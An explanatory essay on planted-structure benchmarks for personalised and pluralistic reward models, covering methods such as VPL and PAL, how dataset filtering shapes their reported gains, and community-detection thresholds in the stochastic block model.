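# What planted-structure benchmarks can and cannot show about pluralistic alignment methods

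## What is a planted-structure benchmark, and why would anyone use one?

Pluralistic alignment is the part of AI alignment research that deals with people who want different things from the same AI system. In many of its methods, people pick which of two responses they like better, and the method tries to infer from those picks which hidden group a person belongs to, or what that person's own taste is. These inferences are hard to check because real people's true groups are unknown. A planted-structure benchmark avoids this problem because its designers invent the groups or tastes themselves. They generate picks that follow from them, withhold the group labels from the method, and measure how much of the planted structure the method recovers.

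### Comparisons, rewards and the pooled model

The raw data are comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of people's judgements on chatbot responses. Someone asked who the South African president was. One chatbot answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The second answer was judged better, and that choice didn't involve anyone's values.

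Developers collect comparisons because judging two answers is much easier than writing an ideal one. They use them to train a reward model, usually a language model with its output layer swapped for one that returns a single number, the reward r. They then adjust the chatbot itself so that it produces responses with higher rewards. The usual link between rewards and picks is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

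P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook with the same title as the survey, derives the formula. It assumes that each response has a positive strength, and that A beats B with probability equal to A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Writing each strength as e^r, where r is the response's reward, gives σ applied to the difference between the rewards. Because only this difference matters, adding 100 to both rewards changes nothing, and comparisons alone cannot show whether either response is good.

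Training finds the rewards that make the recorded picks as probable as possible, by minimising the average penalty −log σ(r(picked) − r(rejected)). The penalty is 0.05 when the model ranks a pair correctly with a lead of 3, and 3.05 when it ranks the pair wrongly by the same margin. The formula does not include who made the pick. A single reward model trained this way on everyone's comparisons is a pooled model, and most reward models are pooled, as Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *PerSPL*. A personalised reward model takes the user as an extra input, so the same response can score differently for different people. Both kinds are usually evaluated by pairwise accuracy, which is the share of comparisons kept out of training in which the model gives the higher reward to the response the user picked.

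### What pluralistic alignment asks for

Fitting one reward to everybody amounts to fitting the average preference and treating other variation as noise. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) object to this in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* and distinguish three things a pluralistic system might do instead. An example from Wu and Bodhwani's (2026) review of 70 works available by mid-October 2026, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, shows how the three differ. Someone asks a chatbot whether the city should expand its car-free streets.

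- Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window" of ideas that a public finds acceptable, means giving the whole range of reasonable answers: expand broadly, expand with exemptions, leave access as it is.
- Steerable pluralism means answering faithfully from a specified point of view, for instance one that puts access for people with limited mobility first.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a stated population gives it. If residents split 50, 30 and 20% over the three options, so should the chatbot's answers.

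Sorensen and colleagues warn of a problem with each aim: covering all views can create false balance, somebody has to decide which perspectives a user may steer the model towards, and a model that matches a population will also reproduce its harmful opinions.

Planted benchmarks mostly test steering. In a typical one, the method receives a few of a simulated user's choices and must predict the rest, which amounts to steering the reward model towards that user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) accordingly classifies personalisation as steerable pluralism. Wu and Bodhwani treat the two as separate, arguing that predicting one person's choices does not show that a system represents the disagreement in a population. The dispute is partly about labels. On either view, perfect prediction of every planted user would not show whether the chatbot presents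 the range of opinion on car-free streets, or whether its answers match the share of residents who hold each opinion.

### A toy example

Suppose two groups of equal size disagree on every comparison, with one group picking A and the other picking B. The pooled model's average log-likelihood is then ½ log σ(d) + ½ log σ(−d), where d = r(A) − r(B). This is highest at d = 0, so training pushes the two rewards together. Whichever response the model ranks first, half the users picked the other one, so its pairwise accuracy is 50%. A model with a separate reward function for each group scores 100%.

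If the groups instead agree on 80% of comparisons, the pooled model gets all of those right and half of the rest, so it scores 80 + 10 = 90%. The model with separate reward functions still scores 100%, but its largest possible gain over the pooled model drops from 50 points to 10. In general, if the groups agree on a share a of comparisons, the largest possible gain is (1 − a)/2. The benchmark's designer chooses a, and so determines how much a perfect method can improve on the pooled model.

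The possible gain also depends on group size. If the second group is a minority with share m, the pooled model predicts the majority's choice on every disputed comparison, and the possible gain falls to (1 − a) × m. With 80% agreement and a 10% minority, the gain is only 2 points when averaged over all users, even though accuracy for the minority rises from 80% to 100% when the model takes account of their group.

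Published results fit the same arithmetic. For *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) built a two-user dataset containing only comparisons on which the users disagreed. The pooled model scored 49.8% and the personalised model 74.8%. In another dataset, the two users disagreed only about the order of the middle two of four pets, and the pooled model already scored 94.9%, against 100% for the personalised model.

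### From synthetic to real-user data

Benchmarks differ in how much of their data the designers made up. Xu and colleagues say their choice of test sets separates "response realism from user realism", a useful distinction because real text can be paired with invented people. In synthetic data, a rule or a model generates both the responses and the preference labels. Semi-synthetic data combines real prompts, responses or ratings with preferences that the designer injects. For example, Xu and colleagues take responses that human raters had scored on several qualities and invent users who weight those qualities differently. In real-user data, identifiable people provide the labels using their own judgement.

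In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) used synthetic, semi-synthetic and real data to test a method that splits each user's reward function into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. For the synthetic test, they made up 60 users with likes and dislikes along ten dimensions, had a language model write 1,200 responses, and computed each user's picks by formula. On one split of these data, a single shared reward function predicted 52% of the held-out picks, and reward functions fitted to each user predicted 91%. For the semi-synthetic test, they took real response pairs from PRISM, in the numerical form a reward model uses, removed any existing preference along one chosen direction, and planted two groups with opposite preferences along it. Personal reward functions then reached 88% accuracy, against 57% for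 a shared one. They also ran the method on unmodified PRISM data and on Community Alignment, a dataset with participants in five countries. On these datasets, adding the personal part did not reliably improve accuracy over the shared part alone.

### The case for planting

That last result would be nearly impossible to interpret on its own. The people in these datasets may have no individual tastes that matter for the responses they saw, or the method may have missed the tastes they do have. The planted runs narrow this down because the same method, with the same amount of data per person, did find strong opposing tastes when they had been planted. Eldagla and colleagues caution that it could still have missed weaker preferences or preferences encoded in some other way.

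Researchers plant structure mainly to have a known answer, in this field as in statistics generally. Morris, White and Crowther (2017), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, write that a key strength of simulation is knowing some of the truth from the process that generated the data. With data from real users, a researcher can check predicted picks against actual ones, but the data doesn't show which group anyone truly belongs to, or whether groups exist at all.

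The designer can also change one thing and hold the rest fixed. *Rethinking Personalized Reward Modeling for LLMs under Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) uses synthetic data with 40 users in four groups, defined by whether they want elementary or PhD-level answers and whether they want humour. The experimenters can make the groups equal in size, or set them at 15, 15, 5 and 5, and see what happens to the small ones. They cannot do this with their real dataset of human judgements on summaries, because nobody knows what its groups are.

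Real labels are also expensive to collect. Each one requires a person to read two responses and think about them, so researchers usually have only a short history for each user. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants, two years after the original study, to try models the researchers had adapted to them. They paid participants £12 an hour for sessions that averaged 52 minutes, or about £5,500 in total. Many research groups could afford that. The larger burden is that a new chatbot writes new responses, which people have to come back and judge, whereas a planted benchmark costs almost nothing to run again. Suitable data was also scarce, at least in 2024, when Poddar and colleagues built their own datasets partly because few public ones recorded preferences that really diverged.

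Invented users also have no privacy to protect. *COPE* (2026), which follows each user through 51 successive interactions, gives both expense and privacy as reasons for simulating them. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023), a book on search engines and similar systems, makes the same argument for email and medical records, but adds that someone with access to the real data must still check that the simulation is accurate.

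Planting is attractive because it gives the benchmark's designer control. In *Statistical parametric simulation studies based on real data*, Sauer, Lange and colleagues (2025) call this control "something of a mixed blessing", since the designer's choices can strongly influence which method looks good.

### What a good score might establish

People draw at least three conclusions from a good score on planted data, and they need very different amounts of evidence.

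Planted data is excellent for testing the most modest claim, that the code works. A personalised model stuck at 50% on the toy data with total disagreement is either broken or badly designed. Eldagla and colleagues found a design limit this way. When they restricted LoRe, an earlier personalisation method, to a single component, it scored 51% on their synthetic users. LoRe permits only positive weights, so with one component it cannot represent two people with opposite tastes.

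High scores need checking too. The same researchers found a formatting bug in LoRe's released code that wrapped every rejected response in brackets and quotation marks. The model could identify the rejected response by its punctuation, and it reached about 98% accuracy on held-out data. With the bug fixed, it reached about 59%. A null control tests a method on data with no group structure, where a sound method should report none. If the choices in that data had also been random, a null control could have exposed the bug, because the faulty pipeline would still have scored near 98% with no preferences to learn.

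A stronger conclusion is that the method finds groups of this kind. Testing whether a new method works in the scenarios it was designed for is an ordinary use of simulation, according to Morris and colleagues. But the conclusion is limited to groups like the planted ones. Eldagla and colleagues rejected invented users who resembled each other too closely and dropped comparisons on which a user was nearly indifferent. Those choices are sensible for checking a method, but they mean the 91% result applies only to distinct users with firm opinions.

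Accurate prediction also does not guarantee recovery, which means assigning users to their planted groups or tastes better than chance. The method matched only about half of the synthetic users to their own planted taste. That is well above chance, but still a poor basis for telling any particular user what they like.

The most important question for anyone outside the laboratory is whether a method will serve real people who disagree. A planted score is at best preliminary evidence of this, because it doesn't measure whether real people divide along the planted lines or differ by enough to matter. *Phases of methodological research in biostatistics* (Heinze, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2022) compares the testing of statistical methods to drug trials. It assigns simulations that cover a limited set of scenarios to the second of four phases, where a method is fit for use "with caution". Early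 evidence from people supports that caution. When Kirk and colleagues let their 530 participants judge the results, adapting the model to each individual brought only marginal gains over training on pooled preferences.

Wu and Bodhwani wrote their review partly to identify where claims in this literature "exceed their evidence". Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 both stated a pluralistic aim and tied it to a measured human population or group. Not meeting both criteria doesn't make the other 41 wrong. Many come from neighbouring areas or pursue other goals, and the reviewers say that leaving them out is not a judgment of their importance.

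Two of Wu and Bodhwani's warnings apply directly to planted groups. A component of a model can predict comparisons well without corresponding to any stable value or community. And synthetic personas, however plausible, are not sampled respondents, so generating a thousand of them doesn't show how common such people are. Wu and Bodhwani ask researchers to state, for every result in the field, the aim it claims to meet, the people whose preferences define success, how they collected the judgements, and the measure that tests the claim. The designers of a purely synthetic benchmark can easily supply most of this, but the only people whose preferences they can name are users they invented.

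## How are groups planted, and how well do methods find them?

A benchmark's designer plants disagreement by deciding who the users are, what each of them likes, and which comparisons they will judge. Some designers write a one-line rule, such as "this group picks the longer summary". Others reuse existing scores, alter the responses, or have a language model play the users. These decisions largely determine how badly a pooled model does and how easily a personalised one can beat it.

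### Planting by rule

The simplest example is Pets, a dataset by Poddar and colleagues. GPT-4 wrote 100 sentences about each of four animals. The prompt always asks the chatbot to talk about one kind of pet, and the two responses are sentences about different animals. Both planted groups like birds most and rabbits least, but one prefers dogs to cats and the other the reverse. The groups therefore disagree on only one of the six possible pairings, and a "divergent" version of the dataset keeps only that pairing.

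For the original Reddit TL;DR dataset, workers read Reddit posts and picked the better of two summaries. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, turned it into a planted benchmark. They kept the posts, the summaries and the identities of the ten workers who had given the most feedback, but replaced the workers' choices with a rule about length, so the labels no longer reflect what the workers thought of the summaries. Under this rule, a majority of the ten prefer the longer summary and a minority prefer the shorter one.

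### Planting with borrowed scores

UltraFeedback contains 64,000 response pairs, with each response scored separately for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. Poddar and colleagues turned these scores into users by assuming that each user cares about only one of them. Their dataset UltraFeedback-P-2 (UF-P-2) has a helpfulness user and an honesty user, who pick differently whenever one response is more helpful and the other more honest. They deleted every pair on which the two users agreed or were undecided, which left about 4,000. UF-P-4 has one user for each of the four scores. For this dataset, they removed the pairs on which all four users agreed and then each user's own ties, leaving about 7,500 pairs per user. On some of the remaining pairs, three users prefer one response and the fourth prefers the other.

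Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2025), in *PersonalLLM*, wanted subtler tastes and many more users. They took 10,402 open-ended prompts and collected eight responses to each from eight strong language models, so that few responses would be plainly bad. Ten existing reward models then scored every response. A planted user is a set of ten weights that add up to 1, and the user's reward for response y to prompt x is the weighted sum of the ten scores:

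R(x, y) = w₁ · RM₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀ · RM₁₀(x, y)

Each simulated user's favourite is the response with the highest weighted total of reward-model scores. Zollo and colleagues draw the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution for random proportions, whose parameter α controls how much users differ. When α is very small, almost all of a user's weight falls on one reward model, so the population splits into about ten types. When α is large, everyone has nearly equal weights and so nearly the same taste. The main experiments use α = 0.05, with 1,000 test users and a database of 10,000 earlier ones. Zollo and colleagues say they do not claim that their users faithfully represent human behaviour. They compare their benchmark to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose tasks were also artificial (telling 120 breeds of dog apart, for instance) but hard enough that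 progress on them carried over to real applications.

### Planting in the responses

Pick-a-Filter instead keeps people's choices and changes the images they chose between. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, started from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset in which people compare two AI-generated images for the same prompt. They took 234 users who had each judged more than 50 pairs, split them into two equal groups, and assigned one group a preference for blue tints and the other a preference for red. For users in the blue group, they tinted either the winning image blue or the losing image red. For users in the red group, they swapped the colours. They tinted only one image in each pair, and it was the winner half the time, so a model cannot succeed by always choosing the tinted image.

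The mixture ratio β is the share of pairs that Chen and colleagues treat in this way. They plant nothing at β = 0, while at β = 1 every pair contains a tint, and anyone who knows the user's group can tell the choice from the tint.

The P-Soups dataset comes from *Personalized Soups* (2023), which treats conflicting preferences as separate objectives. Its method trains one model per objective and merges the models' parameters to suit each user on demand. Ten two-sided preferences would therefore need 20 models, instead of one for each of the 1,024 combinations. The dataset's designers chose three dimensions (expertise, informativeness and style) and two opposing preferences on each, which gives eight combinations. A language model then wrote responses to suit the different combinations. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Personalization Meets Reality* that users built from opposing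 preferences disagree about almost everything.

*PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2025) has the most elaborate users. It created 1,586 profiles by sampling real survey records from the US Census Bureau, adding personality traits, values and quirks, and having GPT-4 discard inconsistent profiles and fill in the remaining details. Its prompts are 3,868 of the 8,011 in PRISM, selected mainly by asking GPT-4 which questions were controversial. For each comparison, GPT-4 first answers without seeing the profile and then rewrites its answer to suit the persona. The dataset records the rewrite as the persona's choice. When a language model played the persona and judged the two answers, it chose the rewrite 96% of the time.

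This procedure always makes the winner a rewrite and the loser a first draft, so a pooled reward model could score very well on these pairs by recognising rewrites, without learning anything about the personas.

| Dataset | Planted users | What decides the picks | Noise in the picks | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 2 groups | A ranking of four animals | None | Divergent version keeps only cats against dogs |
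| UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 | 2 or 4 users | One UltraFeedback score per user | None added | No ties, and no pairs on which all users agree |
| Relabelled TL;DR | 2 groups, 10 workers | Length of the summary | None | Ten most active workers only |
| Pick-a-Filter | 2 groups, 234 users | Original human choices, with tints added to match | Tints always fit the group, original choices keep their own noise | No ties, and no users with 50 labels or fewer |
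| P-Soups | 8 combinations of tastes | Opposed preferences on three dimensions | None | Responses written to suit opposed tastes |
| PersonalLLM | As many as needed | Weighted sum of ten reward models | None | No very long prompts |
| PERSONA | 1,586 profiles | GPT-4's rewrite for the persona always wins | None in the labels, though a model judge disagrees with 4% | Mostly prompts that GPT-4 judged controversial |

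### How VPL infers a user's taste

Poddar and colleagues' variational preference learning (VPL) uses a few comparisons that a user has already judged to predict what that user will pick next.

1. A language model converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises the text.
2. For each comparison the user has judged, a small network called the encoder takes the embeddings of the picked and rejected responses and condenses them into a single vector.
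3. A further layer combines these vectors into a probability distribution over z, a vector that is meant to capture the user's taste. Answers that say little about the user produce a wide distribution.
4. The system draws a z from this distribution, attaches it to the embedding of a new response, and passes both to a reward network, which returns a reward r that depends on the response and on z.
5. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the rewards of two new responses into a probability that this user picks A over B: σ(r(A, z) − r(B, z)).

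On Pets, for example, the user might have picked a sentence about dogs over one about cats three times. The encoder turns those choices into a z typical of dog lovers. Given that z, the reward network scores dog sentences above cat sentences.

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward network together so as to maximise

log σ(r(picked, z) − r(rejected, z)) − λ · KL(q ‖ p)

averaged over users and comparisons. The first term rewards correct predictions. In the second, q is the distribution over z that the encoder inferred from the user's answers, p is a default bell-shaped distribution, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far q has moved from p. The penalty discourages the encoder from giving every user a completely separate code. Its weight λ was tiny in practice: Poddar and colleagues set it to 0.0001 for Pets and to zero for UltraFeedback-P, so on UltraFeedback-P the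 penalty did nothing.

The only information VPL gets that a pooled model doesn't is which comparisons came from the same person. Even so, when Poddar and colleagues plotted the z vectors for UF-P-2 in two dimensions, the two users formed separate clusters.

### How PAL places a user among prototypes

PAL, the method that Chen and colleagues propose, assumes from the start that a population contains a small number K of typical tastes, or prototypes. Each user is a weighted mix of them. In the version called PAL-B, a function f turns a response y into a point in an abstract space, and each prototype k has a function gₖ that turns the prompt x into a direction in that space. The reward for user i is

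rᵢ(x, y) = Σₖ wᵢₖ · ⟨f(y), gₖ(x)⟩

where the angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when the response lies in the prototype's preferred direction. The weights wᵢₖ are never negative and add up to 1.

Suppose K = 2 and, for some pair, the long summary's reward is 2 higher than the short one's under the first prototype and 2 lower under the second. For a user with weights 0.9 and 0.1, the long summary's reward is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 2 = 1.6 higher. If we use σ to turn rewards into probabilities, this user picks the long summary 83% of the time. A user with equal weights has a reward difference of zero and is equally likely to pick either summary.

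Training starts from random prototypes and weights. At each step the system takes a batch of comparisons, computes each user's mix, predicts which responses they picked, and adjusts f, the prototypes and the weights to reduce the error. It learns f and the prototypes from all users' data, but each user's weights only from that user's own answers. To add a new user, Chen and colleagues fit only that user's K weights and freeze everything else. Another version, PAL-A, replaces directions with ideal points, so a user prefers responses that lie closer to their ideal point.

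PAL can work with short histories because it fits so few numbers per person, but this also limits who it can represent. If the prototypes are "likes long" and "likes short", PAL will place a newcomer who only cares about humour somewhere between them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation for anyone whose taste isn't a mix of the prototypes.

PAL was also tested in a purely numerical simulation with three planted groups, where the learned prototypes could be compared with the true ones. With K = 1, the single prototype settled near the middle of the three groups and the model predicted 72.2% of picks. With K = 2 it predicted 84.0%. With K = 3 it predicted 91.3% and also recovered the groups, with learned prototypes close to the planted ones.

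### Three related methods

LoRe (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns a set of reward functions that all users share and gives each user a set of weights over them. For a new user, it fits only the weights. Bose and colleagues show that PAL-B is a special case of their formula.

Li and colleagues' P-DPO builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO is a pooled method, but P-DPO adds a learned vector for each user. This vector is either individual to the user or built from a few shared clusters. All unknown users get the same generic vector.

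*Group Preference Optimization* (2023) introduces GPO, which trains a small transformer on many groups in turn. In each round, the transformer receives some of a group's preferences and predicts the rest, so that it can later predict a new group's preferences from a few examples.

### The scores

VPL and PAL beat the pooled alternative on every planted test below. The figures are pairwise accuracies in per cent, and the VPL rows use GPT-2, a small language model.

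| Planted test | Pooled | Personalised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, divergent version | 63.3 | 100 (VPL) | 36.7 |
| Pets, full version | 94.9 | 100 (VPL) | 5.1 |
| UF-P-2 | 49.8 | 74.8 (VPL) | 24.9 |
| UF-P-4 | 53.5 | 61.5 (VPL) | 8.0 |
| Relabelled TL;DR | 58.9 (ordinary DPO) | 92.8 (PAL) | 33.9 |
| Pick-a-Filter, β = 1 | 75.4 | 95.2 (PAL) | 19.8 |

P-DPO reached 91.1% on the relabelled TL;DR data, almost the same as PAL. On UF-P-2, Poddar and colleagues repeated their test with Llama 2, a larger language model, and found a similar gap (76.4% against 47.2%).

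The gains run from 5 to 37 points, and much of this variation comes from the pooled column.

### What happens when designers remove agreement

Li and colleagues prove that if several people judge the same pair, the best-fitting pooled reward model predicts each response with a probability equal to the share of people who picked it. If seven out of ten workers pick the long summary, the model gives everyone a 70% chance of picking it. That estimate is off by 30 points for the seven and by 70 points for the other three, and the error for the minority grows as the majority gets larger.

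On UF-P-2, every pair left after filtering has one vote for each response, as in the toy example with total disagreement. The filter therefore explains the pooled model's 49.8%, and any other pooled method would have scored about the same.

The filter also inflates the possible gain. The 4,000 surviving pairs are about 6% of the original 64,000. If we count ties as agreement, perfect knowledge of each user could add only about 3 points to the pooled model's accuracy on the full set.

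Pets shows the same effect in published numbers. The groups and the methods are the same in both versions, but the pooled model scores 63.3% when only cats and dogs are at issue and 94.9% when the agreed pairings are included. This is close to what simple arithmetic predicts, since five pairings out of six at 100% and one at 63.3% average out at 93.9%. (The pooled model beats 50% on the divergent version because the data are unbalanced, and it can gain by siding with the larger group.)

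Pick-a-Filter keeps people's original choices between images, and a model can predict many of them without knowing who is choosing. On the ordinary Pick-a-Pic images, PAL with a single prototype, which makes it a pooled model, predicted 71.1% of choices. The pooled model's accuracy on Pick-a-Filter at β = 1 was close to that, at 75.4%, even though every pair includes a tint that the two groups respond to in opposite ways. The 20-point gain on Pick-a-Filter is therefore more informative than the 25-point gain on UF-P-2, because PAL had to beat a pooled model that could still use preferences the groups share.

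Filtering still makes sense because pairs on which everyone agrees can't show whether a method handles conflict, and including thousands of them would obscure the result. Poddar and colleagues say openly that they filtered to concentrate on divergent preferences. The filtered score fairly measures whether VPL can tell these users apart, but it doesn't measure how much VPL would improve a chatbot's predictions across ordinary conversations.

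### Why a few answers are enough

Planted users are also unusually easy to assign to the right group. On Pets, VPL gets between one and four of a user's earlier answers, and the designers made sure that they all compare cats with dogs. Since users never deviate from their ranking, one such answer is enough to identify their group. If the designers had drawn four answers at random from all six pairings, the chance of including a cat–dog comparison would have been only 52%.

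The relabelled TL;DR data work in much the same way, because nearly every comparison shows whether a user likes long or short summaries. To test PAL on newcomers, Chen and colleagues took 31 further workers, randomly assigned 70% of them to the long-summary group and the rest to the short-summary group, and relabelled their choices to match. PAL correctly predicted 91.6% of the remaining choices after ten answers from each newcomer and 92.0% after 100, so the other 90 answers added only 0.4 percentage points.

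Chen and colleagues report this as an advantage of 36 points over P-DPO, which scored about 55% on newcomers. But P-DPO gives every unknown user its generic vector and doesn't use their answers, while PAL had ten answers from each person. The comparison shows that PAL can use newcomers' answers, which P-DPO was not designed to do, but it doesn't show that PAL learns more from the same information.

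Noise in users' answers would quickly make groups harder to find. Suppose two equal groups have opposite rules, and users follow their own group's rule on 75% of comparisons. We would put 25% of users in the wrong group if we judged by one answer, and about 5% if we went by the majority of nine. If users follow the rule only 60% of the time, the majority of nine answers still misplaces 27%. Dong and colleagues call the perfect consistency of synthetic users an idealisation that may not carry over to real applications.

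Poddar and colleagues tested VPL's robustness to noise by flipping some of the answers it receives about a user. With 25% of them flipped, VPL still beat the pooled model, and longer histories made it more robust. With 50% flipped, the answers carry no information, and VPL fell to the pooled model's level, as it should. These results are reassuring but limited, because the researchers flipped answers only at test time, after VPL had learned the types of user from clean data. They don't show whether VPL can discover the types from people who are all somewhat inconsistent, which is a harder problem.

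Results on UF-P-4 suggest that performance falls when users are harder to tell apart. It has four user types instead of two, and some of the earlier answers don't distinguish between certain types, because the designers removed only the pairs on which all four agreed. VPL's gain drops from 25 points to 8.

### When the data have the same shape as the method

Planted datasets and methods both build in assumptions about how people differ, and a method has an advantage when its assumptions match the dataset's. Each user in PersonalLLM is a weighted sum of ten reward functions, with positive weights that add up to 1. LoRe assumes the same structure with a few reward functions. Similarly, the relabelled TL;DR data contain two groups, and Chen and colleagues ran PAL on them with K = 2. Success in these conditions is weaker evidence than success on data that someone else designed under different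 assumptions.

Dong and colleagues compared eight approaches on the same datasets, including P-Soups and PersonalLLM. The most accurate was a reward-model version of Li and colleagues' method, followed by simply training a separate reward model for each user. On P-Soups and PersonalLLM, both beat the other methods by a wide margin, including VPL, which had a perfect score on Pets.

GPO's results varied even more. It failed to learn the preferences of the P-Soups users, even with more data, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the extreme disagreement in that dataset. For new users on PersonalLLM, however, it needed only 30 to 300 comparisons to approach the accuracy of individual reward models trained on the full data. Testing GPO on only one of these datasets would have been misleading.

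### Planted preferences under a "real" heading

Chen and colleagues report the relabelled TL;DR results under the heading "Experiments on real datasets". They disclose there that the labels depend on summary length, but their abstract gives the gains "on Reddit TL;DR Summary" without mentioning the relabelling. A reader who sees only the abstract and the heading will reasonably assume that PAL correctly predicted 92.8% of people's choices, when it actually predicted which summary was longer and whether a given worker's labels favoured long or short summaries.

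The test is semi-synthetic because it combines real posts, summaries and worker identities with invented preferences. The same part of the paper covers Pick-a-Pic, where the choices are human. Chen and colleagues used a single prototype there because they suspected that strict instructions had made the labellers' choices too uniform. PAL did well, but with only one prototype the result has no bearing on personalisation.

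### What the planted scores do establish

The clearest evidence that these methods use group differences comes from removing their ability to do so. On the relabelled TL;DR data, the large version of PAL-B scored 60.0% with one prototype and 92.8% with two. Both runs used the same training data and underlying language model, so the 33-point gain must come from allowing users to differ. PAL's ability to infer the groups from users' choices, without group labels, is a real but modest achievement, since the groups had opposed preferences and the users chose consistently.

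Chen and colleagues could also trace one failure to its cause. A small version of PAL-A, which trains only a small network on top of a frozen language model, scored 52.9% on the same data with embeddings from OPT-350M. It scored 73.0% with embeddings from another language model, DistilBERT, and 90.0% with OPT-350M when that model was trained too. Because length decided every choice, the failure came from how the frozen OPT-350M represented the text.

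Poddar and colleagues ran a check close to a null control by training VPL on the choices of a single UF-P-4 user, the one who cares about honesty, so that there were no differences between users to find. VPL scored 77.2% and the pooled model 77.0%. Looking for differences that weren't there therefore didn't lower VPL's accuracy, though the check doesn't show whether VPL would have reported groups that didn't exist. On UF-P-2, which has two users, VPL scored 74.8%, not far below its single-user score. The two tests use different pairs, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of VPL's errors on UF-P-2 come from the difficulty of predicting the scores from the text, and few from mistaking one user for the other.

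PERSONA's main benchmark gives the model under test a written profile of a persona, instead of asking it to infer the persona's taste from choices. The model writes an answer to suit the persona, and GPT-4 judges it. Models that didn't get the profile succeeded about 5% of the time. To check GPT-4's judgement, Castricato and colleagues asked 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas. Agreement between these people and GPT-4 was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. So people and GPT-4 have similar ideas about what, say, a retired farmer with conservative values would prefer, but the study didn't check those ideas against the preferences of real people who fit the profiles.

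Even on planted data, a system can score better without learning about the user. Zollo and colleagues gave a small chatbot examples of responses that a PersonalLLM user had liked, and the user's reward for its answers rose. The reward also rose when they gave the chatbot the responses the user had liked least and labelled them as favourites. The examples came from stronger language models, so the chatbot could improve by imitating their quality, regardless of the user's taste.

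## When can hidden groups in a network be detected at all?

The planted users in the last section were easy to sort because they almost never broke their group's rule. As a designer adds noise, methods do worse, and eventually all of them fail. Preference data have their own failure thresholds, but finding hidden groups in a network from the links between people is a simpler problem to start with. Mathematicians have located the exact point of failure in important cases of this problem, so they can often tell whether a method failed because it was poor or because the task was impossible.

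### The stochastic block model

Community detection means finding groups in a network from its links alone. Its standard test case is the stochastic block model, which came out of sociology in the 1980s. A designer assigns each of n people at random to one of q groups, then links each pair independently, with probability a/n if they are in the same group and b/n if they are not. Usually a is larger than b. The method receives the links and has to work out the groups, so this is a planted-structure benchmark that uses links instead of comparisons.

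Dividing by n keeps the average number of links per person steady as the network grows. Suppose 10,000 people are split into two equal groups, with a = 5 and b = 1. On average, each person links to 2.5 of the about 5,000 other people in their own group and 0.5 of the 5,000 people in the other group. The mean degree d, the average number of links per person, is (a + b)/2 = 3.

With so few links, exact recovery (placing everyone correctly) is impossible, because about 5% of people have no links at all and any method can only guess where they belong. Moore (2017) explains in *The Computer Science and Physics of Community Detection* that exact recovery requires the mean degree to grow with the logarithm of n. Detection only requires a method to label more people correctly than chance would, by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero as the network grows. Group names are arbitrary, so the score uses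 whichever naming best matches the true groups.

A method can return a convincing grouping even when a network has no hidden groups. Moore describes a random network with 300 links, which a simple search split into two halves with only 38 links between them. Another run found a split with 36 links between the halves, but the two splits were almost unrelated. Because the network had no groups, it would have made a good null control.

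### The Kesten–Stigum threshold

For two equal groups, detection is possible if

(a − b)² > 2(a + b)

and impossible otherwise. The boundary is called the Kesten–Stigum threshold, after the mathematicians who found it in 1966 while studying branching populations. It is often written in terms of λ = (a − b)/(a + b), which is 0 when links ignore the groups and 1 when every link stays inside a group. Dividing both sides of the condition by 2(a + b) turns it into dλ² > 1.

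Two networks can have the same mean degree of 3 but differ in whether their groups can be detected. If a = 5 and b = 1, then (a − b)² is 16, which exceeds 2(a + b) = 12, so detection is possible. If a = 4 and b = 2, then (a − b)² is only 4, which is below 12, so detection is impossible. In a large network of this second kind, no method can sort people better than a coin flip, even with unlimited computing time, even though two-thirds of the links are inside groups.

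Adding links per person helps detection, but adding people doesn't, because each newcomer brings only a few links and one more unknown label. When links are twice as likely inside groups as between them, λ is 1/3 and the mean degree must exceed 9. When they are five times as likely, λ is 2/3 and a mean degree above 2.25 is enough.

For q equal groups, the threshold is

|c_in − c_out| > q√c

where c_in and c_out are the within-group and between-group rates (a and b above) and c is the mean degree. The absolute value is there because groups can also reveal themselves by avoiding internal links. Moore explains the square root by noting that the number of contacts a person has varies by about √c through luck alone, and the difference between groups has to stand out against that variation. With λ defined as (c_in − c_out)/(qc), the condition again becomes cλ² > 1.

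### Why the change is sudden

The comparison with random variation explains the form of the threshold. Moore uses a population of rabbits to explain why detection doesn't fade gradually as the groups weaken. Each rabbit has d offspring. Each offspring inherits its parent's colour, black or white, with probability λ, and otherwise its colour is random. The task is to work out the original rabbit's colour from its descendants many generations later.

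After ℓ generations there are d^ℓ rabbits, of which about (dλ)^ℓ have inherited the original colour through an unbroken line. The rest have random colours, so by chance one colour will outnumber the other among them by about √(d^ℓ). A majority vote reveals the original colour only if the rabbits that inherited it through an unbroken line outnumber this random surplus.

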